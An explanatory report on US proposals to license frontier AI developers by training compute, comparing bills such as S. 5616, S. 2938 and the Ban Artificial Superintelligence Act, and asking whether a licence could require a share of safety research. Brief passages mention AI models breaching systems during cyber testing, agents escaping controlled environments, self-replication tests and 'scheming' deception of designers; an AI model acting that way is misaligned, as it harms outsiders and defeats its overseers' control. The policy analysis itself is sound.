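# Licensing frontier AI by training compute, and whether a licence could require a share of safety research

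## What is a licence to train or deploy an AI model, and what would a safety research share add?

A licence is a permission that the law requires before an activity may begin. An authority can attach conditions to it, suspend it, revoke it or decline to renew it. In the United States, television stations and nuclear power plants need a licence, but companies that build artificial intelligence do not. Several US proposals would require one for companies that train the largest models. A separate argument is that these companies spend too little on making their models safe. A legislature could combine the two ideas by making a minimum amount of safety research a condition of holding the licence.

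A frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers. During training, computers adjust these numbers over weeks or months until the model predicts text or completes tasks well. Deployment comes afterwards, when the developer lets customers use the model through an app or a paid connection, or publishes the numbers for anyone to download. Before the public hears of a finished model, staff can use it inside the company, for instance to write code for its successor, and outsiders seldom see this. A licence to deploy does not cover this internal use if the statute defines deployment as release to customers. A licence to train applies earlier, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do.

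Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, such as 10^26 operations, above which legal duties apply. Much of its appeal is that a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and an official can compare the estimate with the size of the data centre. For example, if 100,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, together they perform 4 × 10^19 a second and reach 10^26 in about 29 days.

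### Licences and the weaker tools

People often use "licensing" loosely to mean any rule that involves the government before a model is released. For example, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists risk assessments, pre-approvals, data centre usage reports and release gates together as possible next steps for regulation indexed to compute. These measures differ a good deal in law, and the easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the developer does nothing.

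| Tool | What the developer owes | If the developer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | An entry on an official list, for itself or its model | It may still train and release, but faces a penalty for the missing entry |
| Disclosure | Information, such as test results or accident reports | It may still train and release, but faces a penalty for its silence |
| Audit | Access for an outside examiner | It may still train and release, but faces a penalty for shutting the examiner out |
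| Blocking power | Compliance with a stop order, if one comes | Release goes ahead unless the authority reviews the model and stops it |
| Licence | An application, and a wait for the answer | Training or release is unlawful |

Executive Order 14110, from the Biden administration, required companies that trained large models to share their safety test results with the federal government. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes it as the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI development, and notes that it did not last. A House discussion draft of June 2026 would bring back a form of disclosure by requiring large frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest current level of capability, to report critical safety incidents, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance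 framework*.

Blocking power is authority to stop a model's release after review, in a system where no licence is otherwise needed. Like licensing, it lets a government keep a model off the market. But if the agency is short of staff and its review stalls, the model ships on schedule under a blocking power, whereas it has to wait under a licence. An agency that wants to block a release also normally has to show why the model is dangerous, while a licence applicant has to show that it meets the standard. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) argues that developers of powerful frontier systems should bear this burden of proof, because present tests can find a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out. It also calls for registration, incident reporting and on-site access for external auditors as complementary tools. It reserves licensing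 and the power to halt development for exceptionally capable future systems.

### What a research share would add

A safety research share is a minimum fraction of a developer's compute, spending or staff time that must go to safety research, meaning work that makes models less likely to cause harm. "Compute" is broader here than in a licensing threshold, which is based on the compute used to train one model. A share would normally apply to the use of all a company's chips, or all its research chips, over a year.

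A licence condition is a duty attached to a licence, and breaching it can lead to a penalty or loss of the licence. A safety research share could be a condition that applies at three points. Before the authority grants a licence, an applicant might have to show that it has reserved a tenth of next year's research compute for safety work. During the term, the company might have to spend at least a tenth of its research compute on safety work in every quarter and report the figures. At renewal, the authority might review the whole term and refuse a new licence to a company that had averaged 4%.

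A licence could require a safety research share before the grant, during the term or at renewal, but these options are not equally useful. A reservation made before the grant is a promise that the company can break once it has the licence. A duty during the term requires somebody to measure compliance while the work goes on. A check at renewal can draw on the company's actual record, but it comes after the company has trained its models, and it is possible only if the licence has a fixed term. A permission for one training run, with no end date, would never come up for renewal.

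A licence that requires each model to pass a safety test may not lead companies to do research that helps only with models nobody has built yet. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for domestic regulation, acknowledges a similar gap in a different rule, a legal ceiling on the risk that each company may run. The ceiling would reward companies for keeping near-term risk low, but might do too little for long-run alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Requiring a share of safety research would support that work directly. But the requirement would measure resources used, not what the research finds, so a company could meet it by using a great deal of compute on safety experiments that teach nobody anything.

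### Where the numbers come from

The best-known proposal for a safety research share comes from Bengio and 24 co-authors, who called in *Science* in May 2024 for major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety, and argue that making models larger will probably not solve the open problems by itself. Their broad list of problems includes honest behaviour under oversight, reliability in unfamiliar situations and methods for seeing how a model reaches its decisions, as well as bias, tests for dangerous capabilities and defences against misuse. A company could reach a third of its budget much sooner under this list than under a narrow definition of alignment research.

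The paper gives no calculation for the figure of one third, and says only that the sum should be comparable to funding for AI capabilities. It appeals for this share without attaching a sanction, and does not connect it to licensing, which it discusses later as a power that governments should have ready.

OpenAI had already made its own promise in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people, and committed to the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later the company disbanded the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported for *Fortune* that the team never received anything close to that amount. His half-dozen sources said that leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, including requests for spare capacity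 between the quarterly budget rounds. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to him, but Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly on leaving that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a second-hand summary of a *New Yorker* investigation, puts the team's portion at 1–2% of compute. This is weaker evidence than Kahn's own reporting, but it also suggests that the team received far less than OpenAI had promised.

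Even a willing regulator would have struggled to enforce the pledge as worded. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to count the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of four years, or 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and nearly all of the pledged compute in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken the pledge when it dissolved the team. The phrase "secured to date" also fixes the amount at the July 2023 level while the company keeps buying chips. If a company's compute doubles every six months, 20% of today's stock will be 5% of its stock in a year and a little over 1% in two years.

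More recent proposals address these problems more closely. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested that the government require frontier companies to spend a minimum fraction of their compute on what it calls transparent safety research, or to donate that compute to outside safety nonprofits. The minimum would start low, at perhaps 5%, so that little harm would follow even if companies in effect spent all of it on making models more capable. It would rise to something like 25% if the requirement produced real safety work. By default, companies would publish the results and the code, and auditors with full access to the records would rule on exceptions. Publication is meant to save the auditors from having to decide what counts as safety research, since a company that used this compute to improve its products would pay for all the work and its competitors would benefit. The AI Futures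 Project acknowledges that companies may keep their most advanced code out of experiments they have to publish, which would make the research less relevant to the models that matter.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites an estimate by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that about 6% of its research compute went to safety. The estimate covers one week and relies on best-effort labels. It is also a share of research compute, whereas the AI Futures minimum is a share of all compute, including compute used to serve customers, and the choice of base can change the burden severalfold. Still, the estimate suggests that a 5% minimum would require little of Anthropic and that 25% would require a great deal.

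Gan, an economist, also models where extra safety compute should come from. A developer uses its chips to serve customers, train and improve models, or do safety research, so more for safety means less for one of the other two. In his main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if development runs at full speed and 51% if the developer moves some compute from customers to safety, most of it early. These figures depend on risk functions he assumed and are not forecasts. His result on constant shares is more useful to a legislature, which has to choose a number in advance. Among the rules he tests, a constant share performs nearly as well as one chosen with full knowledge of how productive safety research will be, but only if safety work does not also speed up capabilities. If it does, fixing the number too early does more harm.

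### The law in October 2026

The United States does not currently require developers to hold a federal licence to train or deploy an AI model. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for sharing models before release. Developers may ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model" and may give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability in cyber operations, so coverage does not depend on training compute. Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. Advocates outside government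 objected to the secrecy of the process, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, urged Trump to publish the framework. On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to run internal controls on their models, have an internal team check those controls, bring in independent auditors and have a board committee oversee the whole process. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* reports that it is voluntary and creates no new legal regulatory system. The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry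 Leaders*. Some states have their own frontier AI laws, which OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* recommends as a starting point for Congress. Bills in Congress go as far as a permanent ban on superintelligent systems, according to ExecutiveGov.

Neither the order nor the accord sets an amount of safety research. Gan makes this point about the accord, and adds that auditors enforcing a rule on compute shares would also have to check how a company splits its compute and whether its safety work advances capability too.

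### Why attach the duty to a licence

Congress could require a safety research share without a licence, by making it an ordinary statutory duty and fining companies that miss it. The case for a licence condition is that the regulator can withhold permission. Under an ordinary duty, a company that falls short can keep training, and the regulator has to discover the shortfall, prove it from records the company itself labelled, and win a penalty that a rich company may regard as a business expense. A company that needs a licence for its next model has to bring the records to the regulator, and if they are missing or unclear, the company has to wait.

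An opinion piece in Common Dreams in October 2026 makes the broader argument for licensing, which is that the law has to act before the harm occurs. Insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that somebody can pay afterwards, and nobody can pay for an existential catastrophe. This is a strong argument for requiring permission to train or release a dangerous model, but a weaker one for requiring a research share, because missing a quota is not itself a catastrophe and a company can do more research the following year. How much weaker depends on whether late research is as good as early research. In Gan's model it is not, because safety knowledge lowers only later risks, and a company that makes up its shortfall next year has already run this year's models without that knowledge.

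## Which US proposals would require permission, and on what conditions?

Only some of the US proposals described as licensing would make a developer wait for a government decision. S. 5616, the most detailed of them, would give a government office the power to stop a release. S. 2938 would require developers to take part in government testing, with no pass or fail result. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 comes closest to a licence, since a company would need permission both to build a large model and to release it. Neither S. 5616 nor S. 2938 sets a minimum amount of safety research, and the sponsors' one-page summary of the 2026 Act does not mention one.

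The proposals also differ on whether permission covers the company or each model. A required share of safety research would fit naturally into a company's licence but not into a review of a single model, because that review ends when the model ships.

### The first proposals, 2023 and 2024

When asked at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023 what rules he would write, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a new licensing agency. It would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licences of developers that broke its safety standards. He also wanted tests for dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers, and audits by outside experts. He said a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide who needs a licence, but he would prefer one based on what a model can do. He gave no figure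 for either threshold and did not specify a review period or licence term. His proposals did not include a required amount of safety research. OpenAI made its 20% pledge voluntarily two months later.

Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired that hearing, and Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, published a one-page framework in September 2023. They proposed an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. They named no compute threshold. To hold a licence, a developer would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants.

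This requirement is closer in form to a research condition than anything in S. 5616 or S. 2938, because the company must keep certain work going for as long as it holds the licence. Congress could add safety research to the list of programmes in a few words, but it would then have to say how much research is enough. The framework gave no amounts for the programmes it listed.

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, proposed a model bill in 2024 that would create a federal agency for frontier AI, sort systems into tiers of concern, and require permits for the higher tiers. A permit before training would let the agency act while a developer is still deciding what to build. The next bill, from a group of senators, did not require a permit for training and focused on release.

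### S. 5616, a review before release

In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) with two Democrats, another Republican and an independent. The bill died when that Congress ended two weeks later, but it is still useful because it sets out a complete procedure, with deadlines.

S. 5616 covers a model that meets three tests:

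- Its training used more than 10^26 operations.
- It is general-purpose, or its developer designed it for work on biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities.
- Users in the United States have access to it.

The bill would also require owners to report any data centre with a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations a second. Such a data centre could reach the compute threshold in about a month at 40% of that speed. Every two years the Secretary of Commerce would recommend changes to the definition, but only Congress could make them.

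The bill's access test is loosely drafted. Nobody outside the company can use a model before its release, so a developer could argue that the bill does not yet cover it, although the whole procedure depends on the bill applying at that stage.

A new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce would run the procedure, led by an Under Secretary whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms. The bill authorises $50 million for the office and lets it hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules.

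A developer that wants to sell access to a finished model first runs an evaluation designed by the office. The evaluation measures how much the model would help somebody create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat, compared with what that person could do without such a model. The developer then sends the office the results and a written notice. The Under Secretary may open a review, which must finish within 90 days of accepting the notice. If the reviewers find that the developer has not done enough to reduce these risks, the Under Secretary may prohibit deployment and has five days to tell the developer.

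The developer can then ask for a second review, which may take another 90 days, and can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who has 90 days to decide. A developer that went through every stage without gaps and met the longest delay each time would wait 95 + 95 + 90 = 280 days, or about nine months.

This procedure lets the Under Secretary block a model, but it does not require developers to get a licence. Section 9(a) forbids deploying a model only if the Under Secretary has already prohibited it. No clause requires a developer to wait for the review to finish, and the Under Secretary does not have to open one. A developer could therefore release a model the day after giving notice, unless the Secretary of Commerce had used section 8(e) to require earlier notice. If the developer had published the model for anyone to download, a prohibition three months later would come too late to recall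 the copies.

The bill also defines "deploy" as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, so the Under Secretary could not stop a company from using a model internally, even though internal use can harm outsiders. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model had together caused a data breach while the company was testing their cyber capabilities. A power to prohibit deployment would not have prevented OpenAI from using the pre-release model in that test.

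Anyone who knowingly deploys a prohibited model faces up to 10 years in prison. Breaching any other duty, such as running the evaluation, carries a fine of up to $1 million a day, and the Attorney General can ask a federal court to enforce the Act. The bill sets no term or renewal process because it gives developers no permission that could expire.

### Could a research share fit within S. 5616?

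Section 5(b)(2) comes nearest to letting officials require a share of safety research. It directs the Under Secretary to issue binding standards for "red-teaming practices and other appropriate techniques". Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. An official who wanted to require a research share would have to argue that setting compute aside for research is an appropriate technique.

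The same clause limits the standards to methods for mitigating chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks from covered models during their development and training. Some safety research would qualify. The clause mentions data curation, so a company could count work on removing dangerous biological information from training data. It could probably also count work on keeping AI agents inside a test environment, because an agent that breaks into another company's computers is a cyber risk whether or not a person told it to.

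Other research would not qualify, including the long-run work that a research share is supposed to protect. Work on whether a model pursues goals that its developers did not intend would count only if it related to one of the five fields. Methods for models that nobody has built yet would be unlikely to qualify, since the clause concerns covered models during their own development.

At most, the bill might allow a required share for research on the five named risks. Even that is doubtful, because a technique is a way of testing a model or making it safer, not an amount of money or compute. If Congress wanted the Under Secretary to set an amount, it would be much safer to say so in the bill.

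Reviewers would have to check that a developer complies with the regulations, but section 5(e) allows a prohibition only if the model poses insufficiently mitigated risks in the five fields. A developer that missed its research share but had a safe model could still release it. It would owe at most $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. If meeting the share would have cost $500 million a year, the developer would save $135 million by paying the fine, unless the Attorney General obtained a court order to make it comply. Unless Congress made a missed share a ground for prohibition, the review procedure would make a research duty no more enforceable than an ordinary statute would.

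### S. 2938, testing first and licensing perhaps later

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal, who had proposed a licence outright two years earlier, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in the U.S. Senate. The bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced models and report to Congress on whether licensing is needed and in what form.

The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose another definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it, according to Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the threshold as deliberately high, to exclude ordinary commercial AI.

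Each covered developer would have to take part in the department's testing programme and give the Secretary whatever is requested, which may include the model's code, its training data and the model itself. Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying. A breach would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum, whereas S. 5616 would cap the fine at $1 million a day.

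S. 2938 resembles a licence in one respect, since a developer that ignores the bill's requirements cannot lawfully release its model. But the developer does not need anybody's approval. If it supplies everything the department requests and its model does badly in every test, it receives a formal report on the risks and may still release the model. The bill sets no pass mark and no deadline for the department to finish testing, and it does not require the developer to wait for the report before release.

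The duty to take part under S. 2938 applies before release. The bill counts anyone who takes steps to start a training run as a developer, and failing to take part is itself a violation. A company that trained a covered system and kept it for internal use could therefore owe the daily fine, even though the bill does not forbid training.

The department would test for a wider range of harms than under S. 5616. The bill's list of adverse incidents includes loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior", meaning an AI system deceiving the people who design or operate it. Alignment researchers study these problems. But the research duty, so far as there is one, falls on the department, which has to develop containment protocols and mitigation strategies from its test data, while developers supply the models.

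A required share of safety research could be added later. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and update it every year. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and outline automated, continuous monitoring of how developers use AI hardware. A regulator enforcing a research share would need records from this kind of monitoring to check how much compute went to safety work. The Secretary could recommend a share and a way to measure it in the plan, but neither would be binding until Congress passed another law.

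The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Developers would not hold individual permissions that needed renewal.

A 2026 U.S. Senate draft from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, contains a title on AI risk with sections on an "obligation to participate" and an "advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program". These headings match those of S. 2938, which suggests that she adopted nearly all of that bill's scheme.

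### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced its companion, H.R. 10538, a day later. The bills combine a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a licence, which apply to different systems at different times.

The permanent ban covers artificial superintelligence, whose definition the sponsors narrowed during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The bill as introduced covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains or are capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, according to the sponsors' release, reprinted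 in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

A broader ban would leave fewer systems to license. Casar also told reporters that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). If the regulator applied the deception test strictly, it might have few large models left to approve. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) cites a softer version from the sponsors' section-by-section summary, which treats a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign to watch for.

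Press accounts conflict over which systems count as "advanced" and would therefore be subject to the pause and the licence. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes) describes a "hard computational ceiling" of 10^25 operations. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the Secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would have total authority to define "advanced".

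The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that H.R. 10538 generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations, and that the Secretary adjusts this threshold each year. Stan also found the 10^25 figure in the section-by-section summary, and Wilkins mentions a rolling threshold. Congress would therefore set the first threshold and the Secretary would set later ones. Landes has the right starting figure but is wrong to treat it as fixed, and Wilkins overstates the Secretary's freedom at the outset.

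The starting threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the one in S. 5616 and S. 2938. A data centre that needs 29 days to reach 10^26 operations would reach 10^25 in less than three. The annual adjustment also gives the Secretary more power than either earlier bill, because both leave changes to Congress. If the Secretary could change the threshold freely, raising it could exempt most companies from the licence and lowering it could bring in many more.

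The pause would begin at once and last until the department was fully staffed and had set its safety rules. Until then, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not already on the market. Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts a finished model. Safety researchers use it often, for instance to make a model refuse dangerous requests or to test how easily that refusal can be removed. Without an exception for research, the pause would stop much of the work that a safety research share is meant to increase.

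The pause has no fixed end date, so an administration that disliked the law could not escape it by leaving the department empty. The companies could not resume work until the administration built the regulator.

Stan reports that after the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call, companies would also have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment. These accounts describe one permission for the company and another for each model. The charter seems better suited to requiring a share of safety research, because it would cover the company for as long as it works on advanced AI. A company could also include a share in its pre-development plan, but it would only be promising to do the research.

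None of these reports mentions how long a charter would last or how it would be renewed. In US banking, a national bank's charter has no expiry date. If the department's charters didn't expire either, it would have to enforce a research share through inspections and penalties while the company was operating, rather than at renewal. Wilkins reports that developers would have to give the Secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. That would make inspection possible, since it is much more access than an auditor of compute shares would need.

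Individuals who recklessly breach certain provisions of the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a 10-year ban from the industry, The Standard reports. Companies could lose their authorisation and forfeit intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable. Sanders and Casar call the sanction against companies a "corporate death penalty" and compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They chose these penalties with forbidden systems in mind, and a much smaller penalty would suit a company that put 9% of its compute into safety research when its charter required 10%.

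### The three bills compared

| | S. 5616 (2024) | S. 2938 (2025) | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations, plus tests of purpose and US access | More than 10^26 operations | At least 10^25 operations, adjusted yearly |
| Training | Free | Free, but the developer must take part in testing | Needs a charter and a plan, after an initial pause |
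| Deployment | Allowed unless the office prohibits it | Allowed if the developer takes part in testing | Needs approval |
| Who decides | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Safety | Nobody approves; the Department of Energy tests | Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Time for review | 90 days | None set | None reported |
| Main conditions | Evaluation, notice, red-teaming and cybersecurity standards | Participation, and access to code, data and model | Safety rules that the department would write, and access to infrastructure |
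| Term and renewal | None | None for developers; the programme ends after 7 years | None reported |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for releasing a prohibited model | At least $1 million a day | Up to 20 years in prison, industry bans, loss of authorisation, forfeiture |
| Nearest place for a research share | Standards for red-teaming and "other appropriate techniques" | The plan for permanent oversight | The charter and the department's safety rules |

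Section 5(b)(2) of S. 5616 comes closest to requiring a research share among the clauses that would bind developers directly, but it covers only five kinds of risk, and a breach could not be used to block a release. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would suit a research share better, because the department would write safety rules and a company could lose its charter for breaking them. Whether the department could require a share would depend on how broadly the Act lets it define safety. Such powers commonly cover rules about how a model is designed and tested, but a rule about how a company divides its budget goes further, and the sponsors would do better to authorise it expressly.

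### Proposals that need no licence

Other 2026 proposals would let developers train and release models without permission, but add duties or emergency powers. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft of 2 June, relies on incident reports, from which the government learns about a failure after it has happened. These reports would not show how much safety research a company had done beforehand unless Congress required companies to disclose that too.

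The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from the summer, concerns systems that are already running and would require developers to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down covered systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause "catastrophic harm", PYMNTS reports. Advocacy groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute support the bill. If Congress defined covered systems to include unreleased ones, the shutdown power could deal with an emergency during internal use, which S. 5616 could not. But it would not apply to a company that had neglected safety research for years without yet causing an emergency.

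Anthropic has lobbied for the government to have the power to shut down a model only if the model is poised to kill more than 50 people, according to a headline that Futurism lists beside Wilkins's article. A headline is weak evidence of a company's position, but if this one is accurate, the government would have to show that deaths were likely before it could shut down a model.

A requirement to devote a share of resources to safety research could be added to any of these measures as an ordinary statutory duty, but enforcement would be weaker than under a licence. The independent auditors called for in the White House accord could in principle measure that share.

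### Congress after the November 2026 elections

Before the midterm elections, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave the Sanders and Casar bill long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported that the sponsors wanted the bill to be a top priority if Democrats won back the House and Senate.

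Landes reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and Wilkins, writing on 11 November, describes their majority as incoming. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, who helped introduce the House bill, then called on the party to put a pause, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda on "day 1". Ted Lieu, another House Democrat, accused Republicans of letting the AI industry "run wild". Neither statement shows that the party's leaders have adopted this bill, and Wilkins leaves open whether moderate Democrats will support it.

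S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 were still in committee after the elections. Both will lapse unless they pass before the present Congress ends in January 2027, and Sanders and Casar would then have to reintroduce them. The same applies to S. 2938. When reintroducing their bills, the sponsors could settle what the texts leave open and add a research share if they want one.

The sponsors argue that voluntary promises have failed. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders writes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each said they would stop or delay work if their models outpaced their safeguards, and asserts that none has taken meaningful steps to honour this. Some employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, have endorsed the bill. Opponents reply that a US pause without an international agreement would help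 China. Casar acknowledged this objection, and the bill directs the government to seek such agreements, but the domestic pause would start whether or not they were reached. The Alliance for Secure AI, a sympathetic group, praised the sponsors for acting but called for "a more measured approach".

Federal rules have some support outside the progressive wing. ExecutiveGov reports that in September, 10 House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up pending bills on AI oversight after AI agents escaped from controlled environments. A narrower bill on incident reports or shutdown powers could attract that support more easily than one with a pause and 20-year prison terms.

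A Democratic majority would not be enough to pass a licensing law over the President's objection. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Trump's June executive order rules out mandatory licensing under its voluntary framework, and in September he told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence and not rein it in. Unless he changes his mind, a federal licence for frontier AI is unlikely before his term ends in January 2029.

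## Does a compute threshold catch the right developers?

The bills in Congress would cover developers based on the training compute of a single model. This measure is good for finding very large training runs, but less reliable for finding the companies doing the most advanced work. On public estimates from mid-2025, a threshold of 10^26 operations clearly covered xAI and possibly covered Anthropic. Outsiders could not say with confidence whether it covered OpenAI or Google.

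### How to estimate training compute

A developer can estimate the training compute of a language model with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. The formula counts only active parameters because many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of the network for each token.

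If the threshold were 10^26 operations, a model with 500 billion active parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens would need a licence, because training it takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Its developer could avoid the licence by stopping at 33 trillion tokens, which takes 9.9 × 10^25 operations, and the model would probably be only slightly worse.

Outsiders have to guess more. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, calculates training compute from parameters and tokens when it knows both. Otherwise it uses the chips and the length of the training run, or infers compute from the model's test scores. When Epoch tried inferring compute from test scores for models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 operations for Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, when the true figure was 7.9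 × 10^24. That error would wrongly put the model above the European Union's threshold of 10^25, so a regulator would need the developer's own records.

### The case for compute

A compute figure is available before training starts and is also easy to check. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that the company renting out the chips can confirm the figure without seeing the model's design or data.

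Training compute also tracks cost, so a compute threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, assuming an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, a price they call optimistic. Most start-ups and university groups cannot afford the larger run. But this protection weakens over time. An estimate they cite finds that the amount of AI computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $70 million run would cost about $17.5 million a little over four years later.

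Heim and Koessler want a compute threshold to serve only as a first filter that picks out models for closer examination. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute is too crude a measure of risk to set the conditions for allowing a risky activity. A licensing law could address this by using compute to decide who must apply and safety tests to decide who gets a licence.

It is less clear whether a compute threshold should also trigger a requirement to spend a share of research compute on safety. Heim and Koessler say thresholds should make companies invest appropriate resources in understanding the risks of their models, which is close to the purpose of such a requirement. They also argue that cruder measures should trigger less burdensome duties. Having to spend a tenth or a quarter of research compute on safety is a heavy burden, so on their reasoning Congress should look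 for a better measure than the compute used to train one model.

### The case against, and the evidence since

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is changing too fast for any fixed threshold to work. She headed Cohere For AI, part of the AI developer Cohere, which adapted her essay into a briefing for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*. Her main evidence is that small models keep improving. On a public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Better data and training methods produced much of this gain with little or no extra compute. But the large models that these small models overtook were older ones, and the best large models also improved over the same period.

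Heim and Koessler replied that efficiency improves gradually, and that a developer who cuts compute without finding a better method still gets a worse model. They also doubted that techniques applied late in training would let a model match others trained with orders of magnitude more compute.

GPT-5 is the best test so far of whether a compute threshold catches the right developers. Like other language models, it was first pre-trained to predict text. Its developer then shaped its behaviour in post-training, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times more compute on pre-training than on post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). New post-training methods that teach models to reason then cut the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance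 to roughly a tenth. In Epoch's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training match the performance that had taken $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

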